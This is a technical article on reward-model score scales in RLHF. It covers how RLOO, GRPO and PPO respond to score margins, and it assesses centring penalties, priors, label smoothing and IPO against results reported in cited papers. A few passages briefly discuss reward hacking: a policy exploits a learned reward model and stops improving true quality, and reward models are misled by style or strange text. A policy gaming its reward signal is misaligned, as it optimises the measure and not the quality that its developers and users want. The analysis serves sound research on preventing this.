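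The division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. Researchers have studied this mostly with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a group of eight answers that splits 7–1 has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the division inflates its advantages more. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, for large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt by exactly 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

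Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Its advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor, and their size again depends on the scale of the scores. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that even with 0/1 rewards, when a single answer in the group differs from the rest, dropping the division makes advantages nearly three times smaller in a group of 8 and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128.

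Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* offers a compromise that subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This removes a common factor k from all the scores and preserves the differences in spread between prompts. It has much the same effect as retuning β automatically, except that the standard deviation also changes as the policy improves. By default, the library still divides by each group's standard deviation.

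Hugging Face's default β for GRPO is 0, which switches off the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always writes the highest-scoring answer, and multiplying every score by the same factor changes only the size of the updates. Hugging Face cites several recent studies in which GRPO worked without the penalty, but Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial because policies trained without it become less coherent. The difference probably comes from the kind of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers began to drop the penalty when they moved from learned reward models to rewards that a program can verify. The case for keeping the penalty is stronger with learned reward models because they are easier to mislead with strange text.

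### PPO

PPO treats each token as a separate action. The reward model's score is added only at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come from each partial answer, and PPO computes advantages relative to that prediction.

Once the value function predicts well, it offsets the average score for each prompt, but it has to learn that average first. If the scores for one prompt are around 300 and the value function still predicts near zero, every answer to that prompt gets a large positive advantage, including the bad ones. Adding a constant to a prompt's scores can therefore slow down or destabilise early PPO training, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Multiplying the scores by k multiplies the advantages by k, as in RLOO, and also multiplies the value function's squared error by k².

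Many PPO implementations whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The reward already includes the KL penalty at that point, so whitening has the same limitation as the RLOO trainer's optional setting.

PPO's clipping acts on the change in an action's probability, as the formula in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* shows. It therefore doesn't bound the score or change the optimal policy, so it can't replace a limit on the scores. In their PPO runs, Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference to the reward. They conclude that the policy changed slowly from one update to the next anyway. Clipping might matter more with scores much larger than theirs.

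### Normalising and clipping after training

Developers normalised scores from the start. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalised their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on answers from the initial language model. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the scores, without rescaling them, so that the dataset's reference summaries averaged 0.

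Dividing all scores by a standard deviation measured once, before policy training, is equivalent to multiplying β by that number. The benefit is convenience, since β = 0.1 then has roughly the same effect with every reward model, and the developer doesn't have to search for a new value each time.

Current libraries still offer such tools. OpenRLHF, another open-source library, has an option to normalise scores in its command for serving a reward model. The documentation for NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes a function that maps scores linearly from one range to another and clamps any that fall outside.

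Clamping is nonlinear and can destroy information. With a limit of 5, scores of 8 and 20 both become 5, so the policy no longer learns which answer is better, and even best-of-n can't distinguish them. The free constant C(x) makes this worse. If it puts all the scores for questions about French grammar around 300, a limit of 5 turns them all into 5, and the policy learns nothing from those prompts. Developers should therefore subtract a baseline for each prompt before clamping, such as the average score of several answers from the reference policy.

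### What one rescaling can't repair

Training can stretch the margins on easily separated pairs far more than those on hard ones. Suppose the labels support a margin of 1 on prompt A and 3 on prompt B, but the trained reward model gives margins of 2 and 12. With two equally likely answers per prompt and β = 1, the optimal policy writes the better answer with these probabilities:

| Margins | Prompt A | Prompt B |
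| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported by the labels: 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Given by the reward model: 2 and 12 | 0.88 | more than 0.9999 |
| Reward model's margins divided by 2 | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Reward model's margins divided by 4 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

No single value of β works for both prompts. Dividing the scores by 2 corrects prompt A but leaves the policy far too confident on prompt B, while dividing by 4 corrects prompt B but leaves the policy not confident enough on prompt A. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't recover the right margins either, because it makes them equal when the labels support a threefold difference.

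A single outlier causes a related problem within a prompt. In the earlier table of advantages, the third answer scores 2 in both the first and last rows. When the best answer scores 3, the third answer has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. When the best answer scores 30, it raises the average enough to make the third answer's advantage negative in both RLOO and GRPO. This is reasonable if the best answer really is that much better. But if the 30 is an error, one bad score has reversed the training signal on a good answer, and rescaling all four scores by a constant can't correct it.

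The scales matter most directly when developers combine several rewards, because each scale then acts as a weight. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores conciseness. Answer A gets 2 for helpfulness and 0 for conciseness, while answer B gets 1.5 and 1. B wins by 2.5 to 2. If longer training triples the helpfulness scores, A wins by 6 to 5.5. Even best-of-n now picks a different answer, although neither reward model has changed its own ranking. Retuning β doesn't help, because it doesn't change the ratio between the two rewards.

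Giving each reward its own weight corrects the imbalance on average. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer has these weights, all set to 1 by default. It normally adds the rewards and then normalises the sum. Another setting, based on GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so a reward model whose scores have grown can't dominate. But this discards the size of the gaps between the answers' scores. With only A and B in the group, each reward adds +1 to one answer and −1 to the other, and the two answers tie however much more helpful A is.

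### Scores that are too flat

Compressing the scores to avoid these problems can make the policy learn very slowly. In the two-answer case, if the policy writes the better answer with probability p, the slope of the average score with respect to the policy's log odds is p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the score margin. When the two answers are equally likely, a margin of 1 gives a slope of 0.25, while a margin of 0.01 gives only 0.0025. Even with a large margin, the slope is small if the policy almost never writes one of the answers. At p = 0.000001, a margin of 100 gives a slope of 0.0001.

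Razin and colleagues generalise this using reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove a lower bound on the time policy training needs to raise the average score on a prompt by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing all scores by 10 cuts the variance a hundredfold, which raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6 if everything else stays fixed. The same bound applies to raising true quality, so training can be slow even with an accurate reward model. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly.

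To test this on real models, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, changing the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. They built a sixth from ArmoRM by keeping its ranking and reducing the separation between answers. After normalising all the scores to a common scale, they trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, three times per reward model, and also trained it on ArmoRM directly. The table lists some of the reward models:

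| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM with reduced separation | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the flattened version of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because quality under the learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given quality with a smaller KL divergence.

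After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was deliberately extreme, so their exact values mean little. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy isn't always negatively related to progress.

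A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that produced the best policy varied by initial policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. High variance makes the policy move quickly toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

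Razin and colleagues normalised the scores first, so their results don't show that larger raw scores are better. If a reward model's scores are uniformly too close together, a developer can multiply them or lower β. It is harder to fix a reward model that separates good answers from terrible ones but gives nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes. Prior constraints could cause this problem, because a policy's answers to one prompt are often similar and Zhou and colleagues' method allows only small score margins between similar answers. To check for it, a developer can normalise the constrained and unconstrained reward models to the same overall scale and compare the variance of their scores on the policy's own answers.

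### When a constraint during reward-model training adds something

If a constraint only multiplies every margin by the same factor, the developer can get the same optimal policy without it by changing β. A constrained reward model can therefore beat an unconstrained one at a fixed β just because its smaller scores make the KL penalty relatively stronger. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models and ensembles more fairly by training the policy with different values of β, each time roughly to convergence, and comparing the reward at each level of KL divergence. Two reward models that differ only by a constant factor would trace the same curve of true quality against KL divergence, so a constraint that improves the whole curve must have changed more than the scale.

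A constraint on the reward model can affect the policy by changing the margins on some pairs relative to others. Once training is over, the developer can't tell from a score of 12 alone whether the answer is outstanding or training widened the margin on an easy comparison. During reward-model training, the developer still has both answers and the label, and sometimes several labels, so a constraint can treat the two cases differently. In principle, the developer could also compare answers and adjust their scores during policy training, but that requires an extra computation for every group the policy samples. With RLOO and PPO, differences in margins between prompts affect the policy. GRPO by default divides by each group's standard deviation, which removes those differences and keeps only the relative spacing within each group.

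A constraint can also change how the reward model ranks answers. The same weights produce every score, so a penalty on large margins alters what the network learns and can reverse the order of answers that were not in its training data. Such a reversal affects the policy under every algorithm, including best-of-n and GRPO with two answers. Changing β or applying a positive linear rescaling to the finished scores cannot reverse the order. The new ranking may be better or worse, so determining whether a particular constraint helps requires measuring the reward model's accuracy on new prompts and on the policy's own answers.

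## Does centring the scores on zero stop the growth?

The scores of the two apple answers add up to 4.5 under Skywork's smaller reward model and to about −7.9 under the larger one. A centring penalty is an extra term in the reward model's loss that pulls such sums towards zero. It takes a line or two of code and needs no extra labels, and Hong and colleagues present one version of it as a way to limit extreme scores. But the penalty doesn't depend on the margin between the two answers, so it can only affect the margin's growth indirectly.

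### A penalty on each pair

Eisenstein and colleagues added the penalty λ(r₁ + r₂)², averaged over the training pairs, for a reason that had nothing to do with growth. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, so they had to remove each model's free constant C(x). To see what the penalty does, let m be the average of a pair's two scores. Then r₁ = m + Δ/2 and r₂ = m − Δ/2, the margin cancels from the sum, and

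λ(r₁ + r₂)² = 4λm².

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margin Δ, and the penalty only on m. If the scores could be adjusted independently, any positive λ would eventually bring m to zero, while the margin would keep growing as before. This is why a small weight was enough for Eisenstein and colleagues' purpose. The last two rows of the table show Skywork's scores for the apple answers.

| Scores | Margin Δ | Penalty at λ = 0.01 |
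| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 102, 101 | 1 | 412 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50, −50 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5625, −8.5 | 9.1 | 0.63 |
| 13.6875, −9.1875 | 22.9 | 0.20 |

Scores of 50 and −50 cost nothing, and the Skywork model with the wider gap pays the smaller penalty.

The formula published by Eisenstein and colleagues has the wrong sign. It adds the squared sum to an objective that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. The term should be subtracted from that objective, or added to a loss that training minimises. The reward trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library offers the penalty, with a coefficient that the developer can set.

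With the penalty, a score of zero roughly means "as good as the average of this prompt's two training answers". Reward models trained on the same pairs then share a zero point, although their scales can still differ. Scores for different prompts remain hard to compare. An excellent answer would score about zero if both training answers to its prompt were excellent, and so would a poor answer if both were poor.

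### How evenly matched pairs can limit the scale

A real reward model scores each answer without access to the one it will be compared with, so its scores can't be set separately for each pair. This means the per-pair penalty does have some influence over the scale.

Suppose half of all answers are good and half are bad, and the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. The reward model gives every good answer k/2 and every bad answer −k/2. Half the pairs then contain one good and one bad answer, with a margin of k and a sum of zero, so they incur no penalty. The other pairs contain two good or two bad answers. Their margin is zero, but their scores add up to k or −k, and each costs λk². The average loss is

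½ log(1 + e^(−k)) + ½ log 2 + ½λk²,

which is lowest where σ(−k) = 2λk. The margin between a good and a bad answer therefore settles at about 1.2 for λ = 0.1, 2.8 for λ = 0.01 and 4.7 for λ = 0.001. A reward model could still score one pair 50 and −50 for free, but it would then also give 50 to both answers in many other pairs, at a cost of 10,000λ each.

How well centring limits the growth of k depends on the data. If every pair has one good and one bad answer, the two scores in each pair sum to zero and k can grow without limit. Centring also limits k less if the model learns a separate score level for each prompt, for instance by memorising over several epochs that both answers to a prompt were good. A penalty on the margin doesn't depend on how the developer paired the answers.

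### Penalising the batch average

Hong and colleagues' version, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), constrains the scores less. It averages all the scores in a training batch and penalises the square of that average. A batch of B pairs contains 2B scores, so

L_BSR = r̄², with r̄ = (1/2B) Σ r(x, y).

The derivative with respect to any one score in the batch is

∂L_BSR/∂r(x, y) = 2r̄ · 1/(2B) = r̄/B.

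BSR's penalty pushes equally hard on every score in a batch. Suppose one of 256 scores is 200 and the rest are zero. The average is 0.78, and the penalty pushes the 255 ordinary scores down as hard as the outlier. If half the scores are 50 and half are −50, the average is zero and the penalty doesn't push on any of them. BSR therefore does not penalise symmetric growth, because the margin within each pair cancels out of the average.

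Hong and colleagues give a different gradient, with the individual score r(x, y) in place of the batch average r̄, and use it to argue that the penalty restrains outliers in proportion to their size. However, this is the gradient of the average of the squared scores. That average equals the square of the average score plus the variance of the scores. BSR penalises only the square of the average score and omits the variance, which measures the scale of the scores.

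In the example with good and bad answers, BSR does limit the scale very slightly, because some batches happen to contain more good answers than bad ones. At Hong and colleagues' usual settings, λ = 0.001 and 128 pairs per batch, the margin would settle at about 10, which still allows predicted odds of more than 20,000 to one.

### What happens to the hidden states

Hong and colleagues traced the growth of the scores to the hidden states. Since a score depends partly on the length of its hidden state, they expected BSR to reduce the variation in those lengths by limiting extreme scores. But under the corrected gradient, BSR pushes all the hidden states in a batch by the same amount along the head's weight vector. This could change their lengths if the average score is far from zero, but it doesn't push harder on the hidden states with extreme scores.

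Hong and colleagues did measure less variation in the lengths of hidden states with BSR, though. In their 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models trained with BSR, these lengths stayed in much the same range on familiar and unfamiliar data. Under the plain loss, the range shifted from one test set to another. This consistency counts in BSR's favour, whatever causes it. It doesn't show that margins stopped growing, because margins depend on the distance between a pair's two hidden states, and they tracked this distance only under the plain loss.

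Hong and colleagues also compared effective rank, which estimates how many directions the hidden states use and is calculated as the exponential of the entropy of their normalised singular values. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the plain loss had an effective rank of 23.3 on its training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark. The model trained with BSR had 33.5 and 33.6. They interpret the plain-loss model's increase from training data to benchmark as a sign of overfitting. But the two models' effective ranks are nearly identical on the benchmark and differ only on the training data. The plain-loss model was the one Skywork published, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

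### Agreement with the gold reward model

For their main test of ranking, Hong and colleagues used the reward models they had trained on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs labelled by ArmoRM, with λ = 0.001 for BSR. Their four test sets combine familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new language models. The new language models were Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B. Hong and colleagues excluded Llama and Qwen models because they were training reward models from both families.

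For familiar prompts and language models, the table gives accuracy because only two unused answers per prompt remained. The other columns give Kendall's τ over four answers per prompt. Each cell shows the result for the plain loss, then for BSR.

| Reward model | Both familiar (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New language models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.813 → 0.813 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
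| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.842 → 0.842 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.850 → 0.854 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

In the unrounded results, BSR was ahead in fifteen of the sixteen comparisons and behind by 0.0002 in the other. The gains are small. The largest, from 0.587 to 0.611, means the share of answer pairs ordered as ArmoRM orders them rose from about 79.4% to 80.5%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, no gain exceeds 0.002. Hong and colleagues report one figure per model and no spread across random seeds, so differences that small could easily be noise.

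The gains are larger for the bigger model in each family, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that BSR matters more at scale. With only two sizes per family, this evidence is suggestive at best.

BSR also does little about the weakness it was meant to fix, which is the drop in τ when answers come from unfamiliar language models instead of familiar ones. On new prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's τ drops by 0.070 under the plain loss and by 0.071 under BSR. For the Qwen model of the same size, the drop shrinks from 0.118 to 0.110. BSR makes both models somewhat better on both kinds of answers, but most of the gap remains.

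### A trade-off on RM-Bench

For a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with BSR on Skywork's collection of 80,000 pairs. They compared it with Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers as well as their content. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to building reward models for text and images, describes the benchmark's three levels of difficulty. In easy pairs, style cues help the reward model pick the better answer. In normal pairs, both answers have the same style. In hard pairs, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

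| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues claim a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks. That figure appears to refer to the hard pairs, where accuracy rises by 7.9 percentage points at λ = 0.01 but by 4.3 points at λ = 0.001, the setting they chose for policy training. Overall accuracy doesn't improve, because accuracy on the easy pairs falls by almost as much as it rises on the hard pairs.

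Random guessing gets 50% of the pairs right, so Skywork's 47.8% on the hard pairs means that attractive style misleads it slightly more often than not. As λ increases, accuracy rises on pairs where style is misleading and falls on pairs where style is helpful. Where style is equal, accuracy falls slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%. The model seems to rely less on style without judging content any better.

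The trade may still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite the RM-Bench developers' finding that hard accuracy correlates most strongly with the quality of the trained policy, while easy accuracy has almost no correlation with it. The penalty is a more likely cause of the trade than some other difference in training, because the results change steadily across the three BSR runs and the run with the smallest λ closely matches Skywork's model. Nobody has explained why penalising the average score of a batch should make a reward model rely less on style.

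### Policies trained with BSR

Hong and colleagues then trained policies with RLOO. Their first experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on UltraChat as the policy, and the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models from the ArmoRM comparison as reward models. Training ran for five epochs on the held-out prompts, with two answers per prompt and β = 0.05.

Both policies steadily raised the score from their own reward model. ArmoRM's score kept rising for the policy trained with the BSR reward model, but it stopped improving about halfway through training with the plain-loss reward model, which suggests reward hacking. The plain-loss policy's early gains also came with a sudden jump in KL divergence from its starting point, whereas the BSR policy's reward rose more smoothly as the divergence grew.

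Centring can't have caused this difference, because RLOO's advantages don't depend on the level of the scores. The BSR reward model must have produced different margins or different rankings. The difference could plausibly come from its slightly better agreement with ArmoRM on new prompts, or from a change in the scale of its scores, since Hong and colleagues used the same β for both reward models. Comparing ArmoRM's score at equal KL divergence would help separate these explanations.

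The second experiment used the 8-billion-parameter reward models, with λ = 0.001 for BSR. The policy was again a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this time fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 data. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 picks a policy's answer over a baseline's, and the length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

| Policy | Average answer length | Length-controlled win rate |
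| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| RLOO with Skywork's reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| RLOO with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract summarises this as a 40% reduction in length and a 7% increase in win rate. The 7% is a relative gain, from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.61 percentage points. Hong and colleagues give no error bars, and with only one policy per reward model, a difference this small is weak evidence of better answers.

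The reduction in length is much larger. The answers are 40% shorter than those of the policy before RLOO and 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with Skywork's reward model. Hong and colleagues present this as protection against verbosity, although RLOO with Skywork's model hadn't made the answers longer. The shorter answers may come from the same change seen on RM-Bench, if the style that misleads reward models includes length. Getting about the same length-controlled win rate from much shorter answers is still useful to a developer who wants concise output.

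### Two tests that found no benefit

*When Distance Distracts* includes an independent test of BSR. The test used gemma-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and a random sample of 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which combines several open preference datasets. The average on RewardBench was 72.25 with the plain loss and 72.23 with BSR. Accuracy on each of the two chat categories was the same with both losses. With BSR, safety rose from 77.97 to 78.92 and reasoning fell from 75.41 to 74.40.

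The same comparison includes two other ways to keep training stable. Normalising the hidden state before the head left the average at 72.25, and clipping large gradients raised it to 72.69. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states are close together, reached 73.57, mostly because it did better on reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the per-pair penalty, not BSR. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on about 200,000 preference pairs and raised λ from 0 to 0.1. Performance on several measures generally declined as λ increased, but they show this only as a curve without exact figures, so the size of the decline is hard to judge. They left the penalty out of their final model, which they trained on 2.8 million pairs and which set new records on several multimodal benchmarks. This shows that a reward model can be strong without centring,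 at least when the developer cares only about ranking.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Hong and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter models show no overall gain on RM-Bench, just as gemma-2b-it shows none on RewardBench. They found a shift from easy to hard pairs, which an average can hide. *When Distance Distracts* reports RM-Bench results only for the plain loss and its own method. The plain-loss model got 84.6% of the easy pairs right and 29.5% of the hard ones, so it relied heavily on style. That model would have been a good one for testing whether BSR produces the same shift.

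Model size may matter too. The gains in agreement with ArmoRM were close to zero for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and larger for the 3-billion-parameter models. Finding no measurable gain on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model would fit that pattern. However, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model gained more than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Baseline tuning is another possible cause. *When Distance Distracts* searched over many learning rates and reported the best plain-loss result. Hong and colleagues fixed one learning rate for each model size and used it for every loss. If the fixed rate was a little too high for the plain loss, a mild penalty could have made up for it, and a better learning rate might have done the same.

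The test data also differed in how closely they matched the training data. ArmoRM labelled both Hong and colleagues' training pairs and their test answers, so a reward model could score well by imitating ArmoRM more accurately. RewardBench has no such link to Unified-Feedback, whose labels come from several sources and probably conflict more often. A small improvement in imitating one consistent labeller might not show up on RewardBench.

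The strength of the penalty is the most obvious possible explanation for Zhang and colleagues' result. If all the pairs in a batch have the same average score m, the per-pair penalty is 4λm² and BSR is λm². At λ = 0.1, the top of Zhang and colleagues' range, the per-pair penalty therefore pulls the average score towards zero 400 times as strongly as BSR does at Hong and colleagues' usual setting of 0.001. The per-pair penalty also pulls each prompt's scores towards zero separately, while BSR lets high scores on one prompt offset low scores on another. In the example with good and bad answers, λ = 0.1 holds the margin to about 1.2, so the model would give a clearly better answer only a 77% chance of winning. A penalty that strong interferes with the ranking loss's effect on the network's weights, so the decline that Zhang and colleagues observed is little evidence against a much weaker penalty.

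## How can the gap between two scores be kept finite?

A centring penalty acts on the sum of a pair's scores, so it limits their difference only indirectly. A more direct remedy is to penalise the size of every score.

### A Gaussian prior on the scores

A bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s gives a score r a density proportional to e^(−r²/2s²). Its negative logarithm supplies the squared penalty, so the most probable pair of scores, given the label, is the one that minimises

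−log σ(Δ) + λ(r₁² + r₂²), with λ = 1/(2s²).

The penalty restrains the level and the margin together, because

r₁² + r₂² = ½[(r₁ + r₂)² + (r₁ − r₂)²].

The penalty λ(r₁² + r₂²) equals (λ/2)(r₁ + r₂)², which is a centring penalty, plus (λ/2)Δ², which penalises the gap Δ = r₁ − r₂. Scores of 50 and −50 incur no centring penalty, but the full penalty on them is 50 at λ = 0.01.

If the two scores can move freely, their sum goes to zero, as it does under centring. The margin stops growing under the same condition as in the earlier weight-decay example:

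λΔ = σ(−Δ).

| λ | Standard deviation s of each score | Margin at which growth stops | Predicted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 22.4 | 5.2 | 0.995 |

At λ = 0.01, the prior on the margin has a standard deviation of 10, so a margin of 10 would not be unusual. The fitted margin is still only 3.36, because a single label is weak evidence. Widening it from 3.36 to 10 would lower the Bradley-Terry loss by only 0.03 but raise the penalty by 0.44.

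More evidence should allow a wider margin. If ten annotators all prefer the same answer and the prior counts once, the margin at λ = 0.01 rises from 3.36 to 5.2. But training code usually adds the penalty to every labelled row, so the penalty grows with the evidence and the margin stays at 3.36 however many annotators agree. A squared penalty is therefore equivalent to a fixed prior only if it counts once per answer.

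### Priors in the statistics of paired comparisons

Statisticians have compared several priors for the Bradley-Terry model, mostly for rating players and teams. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, set four requirements for a fair prior:

- Exchanging two teams must leave the prior unchanged.
- Turning every win into a loss must simply reverse the ratings.
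- The prior must be a proper distribution, with a total probability of 1.
- The prior for two teams must not depend on how many other teams are in the league.

Independent Gaussian priors on the scores meet all four requirements. A flat prior fails the third, and the most probable scores under it are the maximum-likelihood estimates, which are finite only under Ford's condition. The Jeffreys prior, a common default for assuming as little as possible, fails the fourth. In a reward model, the prior on two answers' scores would then change whenever someone sampled a third answer.

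Whelan found one other family that meets all the requirements, a type of logistic distribution. Using it is equivalent to adding imaginary games in which every team wins and loses equally often against an opponent with a score of zero. For two answers and one real label, giving each answer one imaginary win and one imaginary loss would limit the gap between their scores to about 1.1. Giving each answer a tenth of a win and a tenth of a loss would limit it to about 2.8.

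Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, put a Gamma prior on the strength eʳ instead of a Gaussian prior on r. In their estimation formula, a shape parameter of a adds a − 1 wins to every item's record. With one label, the most probable strengths are in the ratio a to a − 1, so the margin is ln(a/(a − 1)), or 2.4 for a = 1.1. At a = 1 the most probable margin is infinite, so using a prior doesn't by itself guarantee a finite estimate. Here, a must also be greater than 1. The Gamma prior also fails Whelan's second requirement when there are three or more items, which matters for datasets that rank four answers to each prompt.

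Caron and Doucet tested the method on the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to whole finishing orders. Four drivers came last in every race they entered, so they had no finite maximum-likelihood rating. An earlier analysis had to drop these drivers, but with the prior, Caron and Doucet could keep them.

The prior also changed the order of other drivers. P. Jones entered one race and finished fourth, while M. Martin entered all 36. Their maximum-likelihood ratings were 2.74 for Jones and 0.67 for Martin. With the prior, Jones's rating fell to 0.11 and Martin's was 0.79. A prior can therefore improve a ranking by discounting results based on little evidence. In most preference datasets, however, each answer appears in only one pair, so there is about equally little evidence for every answer and this benefit mostly disappears.

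### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the certainty that the labelled answer is better with a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is an assumed error rate. The loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ),

and its derivative with respect to the margin is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε). Growth stops at Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is ln 9, or about 2.2, for an error rate of 0.1. This is the same optimum as for a pair on which nine annotators out of ten agree.

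| Margin Δ | Gradient of the plain loss | Gradient with ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −0.881 | −0.781 |
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.400 |
| 2 | −0.119 | −0.019 |
| 4 | −0.018 | +0.082 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | +0.100 |

Beyond the stopping point, the gradient is positive, so training narrows the margin. This gradient never exceeds ε, whereas the gradient of a squared penalty keeps growing with the margin.

The method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. That may be reasonable for misclicks, but it means that the apple answers, which are a matter of arithmetic, would get the same maximum margin as two poems, which are a matter of taste.

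Assuming an error rate in the labels doesn't by itself stop the margin Δ from growing. If a developer models the labels as true preferences with a share ε flipped at random, the probability of the observed label is (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), which still rises with Δ for any ε below one half. Label smoothing stops the growth because it trains the reward model's own predictions to match the assumed rate of disagreement.

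### A fixed target for the margin

Another option is to replace the logistic loss with a squared error around a chosen margin m:

(Δ − m)².

The best-known loss of this form is that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, using β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of answer y. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that this implicit score has no upper limit, so it can overwhelm the KL penalty. The problem is worst when preferences are deterministic or nearly so.

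Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 as a remedy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the derivation. IPO maximises the probability that the trained policy's answer beats one drawn from a fixed policy, minus the usual KL penalty. This probability lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log odds in the Bradley-Terry model can go to infinity.

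Suppose the fixed policy writes two answers equally often and everyone prefers the first. The first answer wins half the time outright and ties with itself the other half, so its winning probability is 3/4. The second answer's is 1/4. The optimal policy changes the log odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by β, which here is 1/(2β). IPO uses this as its target:

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

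At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between two scores is 5. If a share p of annotators prefers the first answer, the gap that minimizes the expected squared error is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is 4.0 for 90% agreement and 4.9 for 99%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same change in agreement roughly doubles the best gap, from 2.2 to 4.6. Using IPO therefore means assuming that near-unanimous preferences differ little in strength.

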